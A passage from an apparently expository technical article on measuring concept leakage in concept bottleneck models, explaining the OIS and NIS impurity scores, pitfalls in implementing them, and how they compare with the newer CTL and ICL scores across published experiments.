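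Retraining at 21 thresholds takes at most 21 networks per concept, or 2,352 for the 112 bird concepts, compared with 12,544 for one purity matrix. The actual number is lower because a niche changes only when the threshold passes one of the correlations. The worked example needs seven networks. Retraining is better for measuring leakage, but comparisons with published scores need the single masked classifier. Results from the two methods should not appear in the same table.

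### What zero means, and what an empty complement scores

With a single classifier, the value that replaces a masked input matters. Replacing it with zero marks the concept as certainly absent in a soft CBM, but gives it a probability of one half in a logit CBM.

A hidden unit in these networks outputs zero whenever its summed input is negative, and a constant input can keep that sum negative permanently. The unit then can't pass on information from the remaining representations. A constant input that only raised or lowered all the outputs together would do no harm, since the AUC depends only on their order. If a new network is trained for each niche, the replacement value hardly matters, because the network can compensate for any constant during training.

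If the complement is empty, the classifier's input is all zeros for every example. The classifier therefore gives every example the same output, so all pairs are tied and the AUC is 0.5. This value is reasonable because no representations are left to predict from.

The function in niching.py can return a value different from this one because it applies a softmax across the concepts before computing the AUCs. The softmax rescales the outputs for each example to add up to 1, so the score for one concept depends on the scores for the others. Suppose the classifier gives concept 1 an output of 0.6 for one bird and 0.7 for another, while the other two concepts get 0.1 each for the first bird and 0.9 each for the second. After the softmax, concept 1 scores 0.45 for the first bird and 0.29 for the second, which reverses their order. If concept 1 had the same output for every bird, the softmax would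 make those outputs unequal whenever the other outputs varied. The published definition doesn't include a softmax, and computing each AUC from the raw outputs avoids the problem.

### Turning niching.py into a NIS

The file contains neither the sweep over thresholds nor the training of the classifier. A user has to write both, and published scores may depend on details of such surrounding code. Several features of the file need attention:

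- The function that finds niches uses mutual information by default, divided by the largest value in the whole matrix. The paper's nicher requires the "corr" mode.
- The default threshold is 0.5, and one call covers only one threshold. The user has to run all 21 and apply the trapezoid rule.
- The code treats each column separately. If a user feeds in 16-number concept vectors side by side, some coordinates of a vector may enter the niche while others stay outside and predict the same concept. The score then rises without any leakage between concepts. Vectors have to enter or leave as a whole.
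- For networks built with the Keras class Sequential, the function keeps only whether each output is above zero. That is a crude but possible decision rule for logits. Probabilities are practically always above zero, so the ranking disappears.
- The file refers to labels as "tasks". For a NIS, the concept labels go in their place.
- According to its description, niche_impurity returns a ratio of two accuracies. It actually returns the mean AUC outside the niches, together with the rescaled predictions.

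The default nicher makes a large difference in the worked example. The hidden mark is right 90% of the time and carries 0.53 bits about concept 1, while representation 1 carries 1 bit. The default threshold is 0.5, so representation 2 is in the niche and the leak does not affect the result.

Stopping the sweep too early is another easy mistake, because many of Python's range functions leave out the end point. If the thresholds stop at 0.95, the integral omits its last strip, and a model with perfect representations and no leakage scores 0.475. The table shows how the procedure changes the score of the worked example. A new classifier learns each prediction in every row except the second.

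| Procedure | NIS |
|---|---|
| As defined, with 21 thresholds | 0.63 |
| One classifier trained on all representations, then masked with zeros | 0.51 to 0.63 |
| Classifier receives the niche instead of the complement | 0.99 |
| Mutual information instead of correlation | 0.57 |
| Thresholds stop at 0.95 | 0.59 |

### Reading the score

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues intend a score of 0.5 to mean that the representations outside the niches contain no information about the concepts. A score of 1 means that the information needed to predict every concept perfectly is spread over many seemingly unrelated representations. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) interprets the scale the same way: values near 0.5 indicate no impurities, and larger values indicate more. For an accurate encoder, the 21-point grid narrows the usable range to roughly 0.51 to 0.99. Some papers multiply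 the score by 100. Galliamov and colleagues report values between about 57 and 77 (0.57 and 0.77 on the original scale) for CBMs and related models on two image datasets.

A model can score 0.5 without having learned its concepts. If every unit outputs random noise, no set of units predicts anything and the NIS is 0.5, slightly better than the 0.5125 of a perfect model. The OIS penalises such a model through the diagonal of the purity matrix. With independent concepts, the model's OIS is $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.58 for three concepts. The NIS therefore needs to be reported with the concept accuracy.

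The NIS also lacks the OIS's oracle baseline. It counts everything above 0.5, whether from leakage or from the ordinary relationship between wings and beaks. This is why the hand-made pure code, whose concepts are correlated, scored 0.66. The distance from 0.5 measures leakage only if the concepts are independent.

Finally, the average over concepts can conceal a severe leak. Suppose that the concepts are independent, that the model represents each of them perfectly, and that a single hidden copy of one concept has a correlation of $r$ with it and predicts it with an AUC of $a$. The exact integral is then

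$$\text{NIS} = 0.5 + \frac{(1-r)(a-0.5)}{k}.$$

The leak in the worked example raises the score by 0.12 with three concepts but by only 0.003 with 112, which is too little to notice. In both cases, the affected concept's niche impurity is 0.9 at most thresholds, so the full table of niche impurities by concept and threshold is worth saving. A row that stays high across the middle thresholds identifies a concept that can be predicted from the rest of the bottleneck. It doesn't show which representations are responsible, but retraining the classifier with one left out at a time can narrow them down.

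## Choosing and training the predictors

Both scores rely on small auxiliary networks, so neither can detect leakage that these networks fail to detect. The published OIS settings are 32 hidden units and 25 epochs with a batch size of 128. The NIS networks have two layers of 20 units, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues don't report the number of epochs or the batch size, so anyone reproducing a published NIS has to guess them.

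With a fixed number of epochs, predictors get more weight updates when there are more training examples. They get 175 updates with 800 examples and 1,575 with 8,000. Predictors for a large test set are therefore better trained and may find more leakage in the same encoder.

### What the dSprites ablation shows

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested how much the size of the predictors affects the scores. They trained a soft CBM and a logit CBM on a version of dSprites, a dataset of drawn squares, ellipses and hearts, in which the concepts are independent. They then computed both scores while varying the number of hidden units in the predictors. The OIS was nearly constant from 32 units upwards and the NIS from 16. They conclude that the scores work in practice without tuning the predictors.

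The plateau shows that extra width doesn't change the result on this dataset, but the predictors may still be missing information. Wide networks can level off at the same wrong value as narrower ones if they are trained too briefly or their inputs are badly scaled.

The result for the NIS may also not carry over to larger concept sets, because the NIS classifier predicts all the concepts through the same hidden layers. On dSprites, 16 units per layer were enough for five concepts, but a bird model has 112 concepts and the standard classifier has only 20 units per layer.

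Unlike the hand-made codes, the two dSprites models had no correct value to compare the plateau with, because nobody knew how much leakage they contained.

### The hand-built test

For this test, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues drew 3,000 samples of the five correlated variables and labelled a concept as present when its variable was at least zero. They then turned these labels into the pure and impure codes described earlier.

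In the impure code, each concept's value comes from an interval (0 to 0.05 if the concept is absent, 0.95 to 1 if it is present) divided into 16 slices. The other four concepts, read as a binary number, determine the slice. For example, if concept 1 is present and the other four are present, absent, present and present, the binary number is 1011, which is 11. The value therefore comes from slice 11, counting from zero, which runs from 0.9844 to 0.9875.

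They then computed their own scores and four disentanglement metrics on both codes, using five random seeds. They report the results in percent, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Metric | Better if | Pure code | Impure code | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OIS | Lower | 4.69 ± 0.43 | 22.58 ± 2.34 | 0.00007 |
| NIS | Lower | 66.25 ± 2.31 | 72.36 ± 1.26 | 0.003 |
| SAP | Higher | 48.74 ± 0.41 | 48.83 ± 0.53 | 0.79 |
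| MIG | Higher | 99.93 ± 0.03 | 99.93 ± 0.04 | 0.93 |
| R4 | Higher | 99.95 ± 0.00 | 99.95 ± 0.00 | 0.98 |
| DCI disentanglement | Higher | 99.99 ± 0.00 | 99.50 ± 0.01 | 0.000000004 |

SAP measures the gap in predictive performance between the two units that best predict a concept, for example in a linear regression. R4 is similar to SAP but non-linear, and it also measures how well the concept predicts the unit. MIG is the mutual information gap. DCI disentanglement measures whether each unit matters for only one concept. DCI disentanglement was the only one of the four to separate the codes reliably, but the difference was less than half a percentage point.

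MIG failed because Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues estimated mutual information with a 20-bin histogram. The units' values run from 0 to 1, so each bin is 0.05 wide, and all 16 slices of an interval fall into the same bin. With 320 bins, each slice would have its own bin and the histogram could detect the code. They take the result as support for using a trained network's AUC instead of estimating mutual information. However, the test compared the network with only one histogram, whose bins happened to be exactly as wide as the intervals that hid the code.

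The test shows that the OIS can detect a leak that concept accuracy and several established metrics miss, but it doesn't show that the OIS measures the size of the leak correctly.

### What a perfect predictor would score

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues don't report what an ideal predictor would score on the impure code, but the value follows from the definitions. For two normal variables with correlation $\rho$, the probability that both are positive is

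$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi},$$

which is 0.290 for $\rho = 0.25$. Each concept is present in half of the samples. If one concept is present, another is therefore present with a probability of 0.58, and a true label predicts any other concept with an AUC of 0.58.

A perfect predictor could recover every concept from any unit of the impure code, so the OIS would be 0.75, the ceiling calculated earlier. The measured OIS is 0.226, less than a third of that.

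The ideal NIS depends on which units are in each niche. A unit of the impure code has a correlation of almost 1 with its own concept and between 0.17 and 0.19 with the others. At the four thresholds from 0 to 0.15, every unit is in every niche, so nothing is left to predict from and the AUC is 0.5. From 0.20 upwards, the other four units are outside the niche, and each of them reveals the concept completely. The trapezoid rule gives

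$$\text{NIS} = 0.05\,\big[\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 + 1) + 3 \times 0.5 + 16 \times 1\big] \approx 0.91,$$

compared with a measured 0.72.

A predictor that does no learning would also have beaten the trained networks on the OIS. Suppose it uses the unit's raw value as its prediction, so that a higher value means "more likely present". The unit's own concept determines the order of the values first, followed by the binary number, in which the first digit counts most. Given the joint probabilities of the five concepts, the AUCs for the other four are about 0.82, 0.74, 0.69 and 0.67, in the order of the digits. The gaps from the baseline of 0.58 give an OIS of 0.29.

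Logistic regression would reach the same value, since its output rises steadily with the input. So the trained networks lost some of the order already in their inputs. The averages don't show where this happened. For example, a network whose output is flat across one of the two intervals would lose half of each gap, and a matrix of such networks would score 0.14.

### Why the small networks missed the code

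If a network has one input and one hidden layer of rectified linear units, the graph of its output is a line with at most one bend per hidden unit. To predict the concept in the first digit of the binary number, the output has to switch between "absent" and "present" three times as the input goes from 0 to 1, and for the other digits 7, 15 and 31 times. A zigzag line with 31 crossings needs 30 bends, so 32 hidden units are just enough in principle.

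Training is the greater obstacle. Each slice is only 0.003 wide. To give a probability of 0.12 in one slice and 0.88 in the next, the network must raise its output before the final sigmoid by 4 over that distance, a slope of about 1,300. A newly initialised network of this size typically has a slope below 1.

The training is also short. An 80/20 split of 3,000 samples leaves 2,400 for training, which gives 475 updates in 25 epochs. The Adam optimiser, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used for their other models, changes a weight by roughly 0.001 per update at its usual learning rate, so no weight can move much more than 0.5. Even if all the weights moved in the most useful direction, the slope would stay below about 30.

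The AUC depends only on the order of the outputs, so a much shallower zigzag would also score well. But the network is trained to minimise a loss, and a shallow zigzag barely lowers it. Most of the early reduction in loss comes from the large gap between the two intervals, which contains no excess information. Doubling the number of hidden units changes little here, so a plateau can appear far below the correct value.

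Leaks in trained encoders may be coarser than this extreme code and easier to read, so it would be wrong to treat the measured share of 30% as a general correction factor and multiply every published OIS by three.

### Sampling noise and the score of a pure model

Chance errors in the AUCs push the OIS upwards, as the pure code's 0.047 showed. If the $k(k-1)$ off-diagonal gaps of a pure model have a typical error of $s$ and the diagonal gaps are zero, then

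$$\text{OIS} \approx \frac{2}{k}\sqrt{k(k-1)\,s^2} = 2s\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{k}}.$$

The error of 0.026 that would explain the pure code's score is plausible for 600 test examples. If the two matrices use different splits, the errors of two AUCs combine and $s$ is about 0.031, which gives an OIS of 0.055. If they use the same split, most of the error cancels, so $s$ is about 0.012 and the OIS is 0.021. The measured OIS lies between these two values.

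Adding concepts does not remove this noise. The square root approaches 1 as $k$ grows, so with an error of 0.04 a pure model scores about 0.07 for five concepts and 0.08 for 112. Averaging over thousands of entries makes the score more stable, but it is still too high.

Rare concepts make it worse. For an AUC near 0.5, the standard error with $n_1$ positive and $n_0$ negative test examples is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_0 + 1}{12\,n_1 n_0}}.$$

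With 200 examples, this is 0.04 if half are positive but 0.09 if only ten are. A few rare concepts can therefore contribute more to the OIS than a moderate leak between common ones.

The OIS is approximately the square root of the sum of the squared contributions from noise and leakage. If leakage alone would give a model an OIS of 0.05 and noise alone would give 0.07, the model scores about 0.09. Noise therefore makes small leaks hard to detect but barely changes the score when the leak is large. Removing the noise in this way lowers the impure code's score from 0.226 to 0.221.

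The NIS averages the AUCs without squaring them, so positive and negative errors partly cancel and noise doesn't push the score in one direction. The score still varies between runs, and the confidence intervals of the two codes were fairly wide compared with the 6-point difference between them.

### A weak predictor can also raise the OIS

Apart from noise, the measured excess in each off-diagonal entry is a lower bound, because a better predictor could only find more leakage there. The OIS as a whole is not, since a weak predictor can also raise it through the diagonal. If the predictor cannot read a unit's own concept, that unit's diagonal entry drops below 1 and the OIS rises.

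Suppose a model has five independent concepts, and an ideal predictor would reach an AUC of 1 on the diagonal and 0.60 everywhere else. The table shows the AUCs weaker predictors might reach.

| Predictor | Diagonal AUC | Off-diagonal AUC | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Somewhat weak | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Very weak | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.19 |

The very weak predictor detects less than half of the excess but gives the highest score. Someone who improved it slightly would see the OIS fall and might conclude that the model leaks less than they had thought.

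A single number from a CBM rarely causes this problem, because it usually rises with the probability of its own concept. Vectors and units from unsupervised models are more at risk. A unit might encode "round" as a narrow band in the middle of its range, which a briefly trained network could miss. The oracle predictors don't have this difficulty, because a binary label is a very easy input. Reporting the mean of the diagonal next to the OIS shows whether the score is inflated because the predictors read the units' own concepts poorly.

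### Information that a limited predictor can use

Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited ability. Each unit of the impure code has one bit of information about each of the other concepts, whereas a true label has only 0.019 bits. A predictor that can tell the two large intervals apart but not the slices would get the same 0.019 bits from the impure code and reveal no leakage.

What the scores measure is closer to usable information, the amount that a predictor from a chosen family can extract. If $F$ is the family and $\ell$ is the logarithmic loss, the usable information that $A$ provides about $B$ is

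$$I_F(A \to B) = \min_{\text{constant } q}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(q, B)\big] \;-\; \min_{f \in F}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(A), B)\big].$$

The first term is the loss of the best predictor that ignores $A$, and the second is the loss of the best predictor in the family that uses it. The difference equals the mutual information if the family contains every possible function, but it can be much lower for a smaller family. Training may also fail to find the best member of the family, which lowers the result further.

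Rewriting the input can increase usable information but not mutual information. For example, stretching the interval from 0.95 to 1 adds no information, but it makes the slices easier for a small network to read. A low score is therefore relative to the predictor family, the training method and the input representation.

The most relevant family is usually the one that contains the model's own label predictor, because that is the network that could use the hidden information. The label predictor may well extract information that the auxiliary predictor cannot. In the tabular experiments of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, the label predictors had hidden layers of up to 128 units and trained on 2,000 examples for 300 epochs in batches of 32. That is 18,900 updates, about a hundred times as many as an OIS predictor gets from the 1,000 test samples. Joint training also adjusts the encoder,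 so the code can develop to suit the label predictor, while the auxiliary network has to learn to decode it from scratch.

A network with 32 hidden units might also find a leak that the label predictor cannot use. If decoding the leaked information requires a nonlinear function, a linear label predictor cannot exploit it, even though the leak is real.

### Practical settings

The original settings are still needed for comparisons with published scores. For judging a particular model, a second set of predictors with fewer limitations is worth the extra effort:

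- Compute the AUC of each unit's raw value before training anything, and replace it by 1 minus the AUC if it is below 0.5. This costs almost nothing. A trained predictor that does clearly worse has not been trained properly.
- Standardise the inputs, using the mean and standard deviation of the training part. This matters most for logits and vectors, whose scales can vary widely. It only doubles the width of the slices in the impure code, so for single numbers it also helps to try ranks, which would widen the slices from 0.003 to an average of 0.03 of the full range.
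- Try several families of predictors, such as logistic regression, a larger network, boosted trees and nearest neighbours, as well as a network with the label predictor's architecture. Nearest neighbours would do well on the impure code, because even its emptiest slices contain about 55 of the 2,400 training examples.
- Choose the best family for each entry on separate validation data. Picking the highest of five test AUCs that each have an independent error of 0.04 adds almost 0.05 on average, which looks like leakage.
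- Train until the validation loss stops falling, instead of for a fixed 25 epochs. With 112 concepts, one can screen all the pairs with a fast method first and reserve the long training runs for those that matter most to the task or to planned interventions.

Kazhdan's function niche_impurity can compute the NIS with any classifier that has a predict_proba method, but the method must return one array with a column for each concept. Some multi-output classifiers in scikit-learn, including nearest neighbours and random forests, return a list of arrays instead, which makes the function fail. Wrapping the classifier in OneVsRestClassifier gives the right format. Nearest neighbours also need retraining for each niche, because setting inputs to zero can move an example far from all the training data.

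Finally, the whole computation should be repeated over several random seeds and data splits, averaging the difference matrices before computing the norm so that positive and negative errors can cancel. Averaging the scores doesn't have this effect. If five splits each give a noisy OIS for a pure model, the mean is just as inflated as the individual scores. With five-fold cross-validation, where each example is in the test fold exactly once, averaging the matrices would reduce the error per entry by a factor of about $\sqrt{5}$ and lower the pure code's score from 0.047 to roughly 0.02. The published procedure doesn't include this step, so a score computed this way should be labeled to distinguish it from the original.

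## How the scores behave on trained models

Nobody knows how much leakage a trained model contains, so researchers test the scores indirectly. They either make a change that should increase leakage and check whether the scores rise, or compare the scores with what happens when users correct concepts.

### Different bottlenecks and smaller networks

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran the first such tests on three synthetic datasets, training every model with five random seeds. TabularToy, which has seven input numbers per example, is a version of the three-coordinate task from Mahinpei and colleagues' informal test. dSprites consists of drawings and has five concepts, while 3dshapes consists of images of a solid object in a coloured room and has six. Each dataset has a setting that makes the concepts depend on one another. In dSprites, for instance, it can limit each shape to half of the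 available sizes.

One test compared soft CBMs with logit CBMs. Another used concept whitening, which aligns the channels of a network layer with individual concepts and reduces the correlations between them. Each concept then has a feature map, a grid of activations covering the image. The second test scored both the full maps and a version that reduces each map to a single number.

Both scores were higher for logits than for probabilities, and higher for whole maps than for single numbers, except that the NIS failed to detect the logit CBM's extra impurities on 3dshapes. "Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation" suggests that this task may be complex enough to make both kinds of CBM spread information about the concepts across all their units, but it does not test this explanation.

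The whitening comparison is an easy test because the single number is computed from the map and cannot contain more information than the map. Comparing logits with probabilities is harder to interpret. Converting a logit to a probability is reversible, so it removes no information, but it shrinks the difference between 3.5 and 4.6 to that between 0.97 and 0.99, which a small predictor may fail to detect. The logit models may have leaked more, or their leakage may only have been easier to detect. Converting the soft models' outputs to logits before scoring them would help separate these explanations.

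Using TabularToy with independent concepts, they also shrank either the encoder or the label predictor while keeping the other at full size, with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. Shrinking either network raised the OIS and lowered concept accuracy, and shrinking the encoder had the larger effect. They argue that a network with too little capacity has to put information into its concept units that doesn't belong there.

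This is plausible for the label predictor. If it is too small to compute the task from the concepts, training moves part of that computation into the encoder, whose units then carry results that depend on several concepts. A small encoder, however, may have a higher OIS simply because it predicts the concepts less accurately, which lowers the diagonal of the purity matrix and raises the score without any excess information. *Certified, Not Explained* (2026) traced 54% to 60% of the squared OIS of five vision models to the diagonal. The 2023 result therefore shows that small encoders have worse concept units, but not that they leak more.

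### A shortcut in the background

For the next test, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added a misleading clue to dSprites. The task has eight classes, numbered 0 to 7, which depend only on the five concepts. In a random 75% of the training images, they set the background shade to 0.1 times the class number. They trained one CBM on the modified training set and an identical one on the original images.

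The CBM with the planted clue had higher task accuracy on validation data than the one without it, and their concept accuracy was similar. On original images, both still predicted the concepts well, but the CBM with the clue performed poorly on the task. Its OIS and NIS were also significantly higher. These results suggest that its concept units encode the background as well as the concepts.

Concept accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem, so this is some of the best evidence that the scores are useful. The background color explains the drop in task accuracy. Class 0 keeps its black background, since 0.1 times 0 is 0, and every original test image also has a black background, so a model that relies on the background will tend to predict class 0 too often.

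The scores can detect such a shortcut because the class depends on the concepts, so a unit that follows the background also reveals something about the other concepts. But they can detect it only on images with shaded backgrounds, and the paper does not specify which images the scores were computed on. If they were the original images, the background never varied, and the higher scores must reflect some other change in the encoder.

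### Interventions that help and interventions that hurt

The most practical use claimed for the scores is indicating when interventions are safe. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a soft CBM and a logit CBM on dSprites with independent concepts, and the two had fairly similar task and concept accuracy. Correcting randomly chosen concepts raised the soft model's task accuracy but significantly lowered the logit model's. The logit model also had considerably higher OIS and NIS.

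The percentile rule for correcting logits could have caused the harm from interventions. To rule this out, the researchers trained two logit CBMs with encoders of the same size. One had a label predictor with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, and the other had one with layers of 8 and 4. The model with the larger label predictor was about 4% more accurate at the task, and concept accuracy was similar. Interventions improved this model but harmed the one with the smaller label predictor, which also had considerably higher impurity scores.

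Both comparisons support the claim, but two pairs of models are too few to establish a score below which interventions are safe. In the second pair, some of the harm may come from the label predictor rather than a corrupted code, because a very small predictor may be unable to compute the classes from exact concept values, however pure the encoder is.

In concept embedding models (CEMs), a higher OIS can even accompany a better response to interventions. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) introduces IntCEM, a CEM whose training prepares it for interventions. IntCEM had a higher OIS than an ordinary CEM on all tasks but one, yet it responded better to interventions. The paper suggests that leakage may contribute to this, because the model can learn to use the extra information when a user corrects a concept. A high OIS therefore doesn't reliably predict a poor response to interventions in models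 that represent concepts as vectors.

### Does more supervision give purer concepts?

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also used the scores to compare eight methods with different amounts of supervision:

| What the method learns from | Methods |
|---|---|
| Concept labels and task labels | Soft CBM, concept whitening |
| Task labels only | Completeness-aware concept discovery (CCD), self-explaining neural networks (SENN) |
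| Pairs of images that share at least one property | Two variational autoencoders, Ada-GVAE and Ada-MLVAE |
| Images only | Two variational autoencoders, VAE and β-VAE |

Small networks trained to predict the task from each method's representations performed about equally well, which suggests the representations were similarly useful. The impurity scores, however, varied widely between methods.

The soft CBM had the lowest OIS throughout. Concept whitening receives the same labels, but its OIS was at least as high as that of unsupervised methods. CCD and SENN learn from task labels, but they scored worse than some of the autoencoders, which don't use those labels. Fully unsupervised autoencoders scored better than those that learned from pairs of images. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues conclude that supervision alone may not be enough to make concepts pure.

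The soft CBM also had the lowest NIS, but the order of the autoencoders reversed, with those that learned from pairs scoring better than the unsupervised ones. In a follow-up test, a network that received all of a model's units predicted the concepts less accurately for the autoencoders that learned from pairs. Their lower NIS was therefore at least partly due to missing information, as with the bottleneck full of random noise, but to a lesser degree.

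A gap in OIS between a CBM and an autoencoder is weak evidence of which one leaks more. Units that correspond poorly to any single concept lower the diagonal of the purity matrix, and the greedy matching may pair them badly. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute the high scores of CCD and SENN to concept information spread across the whole representation. Comparisons between CBMs with similar diagonals are safer.

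The methods ranked in the same order whether the concepts were independent or strongly dependent, which the paper takes as evidence that the scores are robust to correlations. This supports using the scores to rank models on one dataset, but it does not show that a score of 0.2 means the same thing on two different datasets.

### Two rival scores and a yardstick

Parisini and colleagues re-tested the OIS and NIS against two scores of their own, which estimate mutual information directly. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) measures how much more a unit reveals about the task label than its true concept does:

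$$\text{CTL}_i = \frac{\max(0,\, D_i)}{H(Y)}, \qquad \text{where} \qquad D_i = I(Y;\hat{C}_i) - I(Y;C_i).$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, or the uncertainty about it before seeing anything else. Dividing by it keeps the score between 0 and 1. Suppose two classes are equally common, and predicting the class from the true wing colour is wrong 25% of the time. Wing colour then carries 0.19 bits of information about the class. If predicting the class from the wing unit is wrong only 10% of the time, the unit carries 0.53 bits, and its CTL is 0.34. The model's CTL is the mean over all concepts.

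The interconcept leakage score (ICL) makes a similar comparison for pairs of concepts. It first scales the information that two variables share by their entropies:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{I(A;B)}{\sqrt{H(A)\,H(B)}}.$$

It then subtracts the value for the two true concepts from the value for the two learned units:

$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; J(\hat{C}_i,\hat{C}_j) - J(C_i,C_j)\big).$$

The model's ICL is the mean over all pairs of different concepts. Both scores replace negative values with zero, so lost information does not raise them as it raises the OIS.

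The ICL compares learned units with each other, while the OIS compares them with the true concepts. If two units both rise slightly when the background is bright, they share information, so their ICL may rise even if neither carries information about the other's concept. The ICL can therefore detect some shared information that the OIS misses, but it does not exactly measure inter-concept leakage as defined at the start.

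Neither score requires training a network. Parisini and colleagues estimate mutual information from the distances between each example and its three nearest neighbours. The bias of such estimates depends on the number of dimensions, so for CEMs they use simpler measures without a baseline, rather than subtracting a value for a true label from a value for a 16-number vector. The OIS formula can score vectors without changes.

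As a yardstick for all the scores, they use an intervention score:

$$S_{\text{int}} = A_{\text{ref}} - A_{\text{int}}.$$

$A_{\text{int}}$ is the model's task accuracy after a user has replaced every concept with its true value. $A_{\text{ref}}$ is the accuracy of a label predictor of the same design trained on the true concepts from the start. If $A_{\text{ref}}$ is 95% and $A_{\text{int}}$ is 65%, the intervention score is the difference, 0.30. Subtracting from $A_{\text{ref}}$ allows for a label predictor that is too small for the task, which was the complication in the 2023 experiment. The order of the corrections doesn't matter, because the score uses only the accuracy after the last one.

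### Similar accuracy, different leakage

Parisini and colleagues first looked for pairs of models that were indistinguishable under ordinary evaluation. Here $\lambda$ is the concept weight in the joint training loss, and each cell lists the two models in the same order.

| Dataset | Models | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, correlation 0.25 | Soft, λ = 5; logit, λ = 5 | 0.993; 0.995 | 0.990; 0.991 | 0.000; 0.301 |
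| dSprites, independent concepts | Logit, λ = 5; logit, λ = 0.5 | 0.993; 0.992 | 0.965; 0.965 | 0.000; 0.139 |
| 3dshapes, independent concepts | Soft, λ = 0.1; soft, λ = 0.01 | 1.000; 1.000 | 1.000; 1.000 | 0.000; 0.674 |

Together, the CTL and ICL identified the model with more leakage in all three pairs, with little uncertainty. The OIS's confidence intervals were too wide to separate any pair, even the third, where the difference is very large. This is a serious failure for a score meant to detect what accuracy misses.

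The wide intervals come from training new predictors for each evaluation. The TabularToy test set has 1,000 examples, so the standard 80/20 split leaves only 200 for computing the AUCs. Averaging the difference matrices over many splits would narrow the intervals, but Parisini and colleagues used the original implementation with its default settings. Their result shows that a few standard OIS runs are not enough to compare two models, but not whether a more careful OIS would have separated the pairs.

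They then tested hard CBMs, which they regard as free of leakage by construction. The CTL and ICL were close to zero on all the datasets, but the OIS was clearly above zero in every case and about as high as for the leaky models in the matched pairs. In these tests, the OIS alone was not enough to distinguish a model with serious leakage from one that supposedly had none.

The NIS was also high for every hard CBM. On the three matched pairs, it tended to be lower for the model with more leakage, when it should have been higher. Three pairs are too few to generalize from, but together with the 2023 failure on 3dshapes, they make it hard to justify using the NIS alone to choose between models.

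### Correlations with the intervention score

For a broader test, Parisini and colleagues trained soft and logit CBMs with six to nine values of $\lambda$ on each of eight datasets. Six were versions of the three synthetic datasets with weak or strong dependence between concepts. The other two were CUB and HAM10K, a set of skin-lesion images with 18 concepts and a benign-or-malignant label. They trained each type of model on five folds, evaluated every score five times per model and correlated it with the intervention score. A good leakage score should have a high positive correlation. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

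| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, correlation 0.25 | 0.75* | 0.69* | 0.49 |
| TabularToy, correlation 0.75 | 0.54* | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, independent | 0.83* | 0.68* | 0.70* |
| dSprites, dependent | 0.67* | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, independent | 0.84* | 0.86* | 0.82* |
| 3dshapes, dependent | 0.79* | 0.69* | 0.70* |
| CUB | 0.72* | 0.67* | 0.44 |
| HAM10K | 0.49* | 0.41 | −0.06 |

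Parisini and colleagues state that their scores systematically outperform the OIS on all the datasets. The CTL does have a higher correlation than the OIS in every row. The ICL has a slightly lower correlation than the OIS in three rows, although it reaches significance on five datasets and the OIS on only three.

The ICL is the fairer comparison, because the OIS isn't meant to measure information about the task. The intervention score measures lost task accuracy, so it favours a score that uses the task label. The OIS and ICL perform about equally well on the image datasets with computer-drawn shapes, but the ICL does better on TabularToy and the two sets of real photographs.

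Noise also puts the OIS at a disadvantage, because the analysis includes the variation between repeated evaluations, which pulls a noisy score's correlation towards zero. HAM10K is an extreme case because its test set has about 650 images, and the standard split leaves about 130 of them for computing the AUCs. With so few images, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.05 even for a concept that half of them have. The correlation of −0.06 is therefore weak evidence about what the OIS could detect with more data, but it is a good reason not to rely on the score with a test set of this size.

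Parisini and colleagues proposed two of the three scores in the table and also chose the intervention score as the measure to compare them against, so the results call for some caution. They did, however, publish their code and report the datasets where the OIS did well. They also accept that good performance under interventions doesn't rule out leakage, since a unit can hold extra information that the label predictor hardly uses. In CEMs, the intervention score can even be zero despite severe leakage, which is consistent with the earlier result for IntCEM. The correlations therefore measure how well each score predicts one consequence of leakage in soft and logit CBMs, and a score could detect real leakage that doesn't have this consequence.

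Parisini and colleagues disagree with the 2023 work about how to measure leakage, but their scores also support some of its conclusions about what causes it. In their experiments, soft CBMs reached lower leakage than logit CBMs could at any concept weight. They also trained soft CBMs with a linear label predictor on a task that no linear predictor could solve from the true concepts. Leakage was higher than on a linear task in seven of nine comparisons, which fits the earlier finding about small label predictors. Leakage also rose in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed some of the concepts.

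Other researchers have started to use the new scores. *CBM-Bench* (2026) adopts the CTL as its measure of leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both scores for four architectures, and its results illustrate that low scores do not show that a model uses its concepts at all. An energy-based model had a CTL of 0.0017 and an ICL of 0.0000 only because it predicted the label from the image and not from its concepts.

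### The scores on bird photographs

Galliamov and colleagues used the OIS and NIS to test whether their information penalty reduces leakage on CUB. They scored models with all 112 concepts, then with half of the concepts removed, either at random or by dropping the concept groups most informative about the species. Removing informative concepts should encourage leakage, because a jointly trained model can recover accuracy by encoding the missing information in the remaining units.

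The table gives the scores in percent, first without the penalty and then with the version of the penalty that estimates mutual information directly. The autoregressive CBM predicts concepts one after another, and the probabilistic CBM predicts a distribution for each concept.

| Model | OIS, all concepts | OIS, informative half removed | NIS, all concepts | NIS, informative half removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
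| Hard, independent training | 3.77 → 3.69 | 14.27 → 14.00 | 65.15 → 64.89 | 74.16 → 73.13 |
| Hard, joint training | 4.31 → 2.56 | 15.71 → 12.47 | 65.03 → 59.52 | 77.02 → 71.09 |
| Autoregressive CBM | 3.90 → 2.72 | 14.16 → 11.09 | 62.30 → 59.96 | 63.40 → 60.77 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 4.30 → 2.57 | 16.01 → 13.05 | 64.22 → 59.81 | 76.92 → 73.08 |
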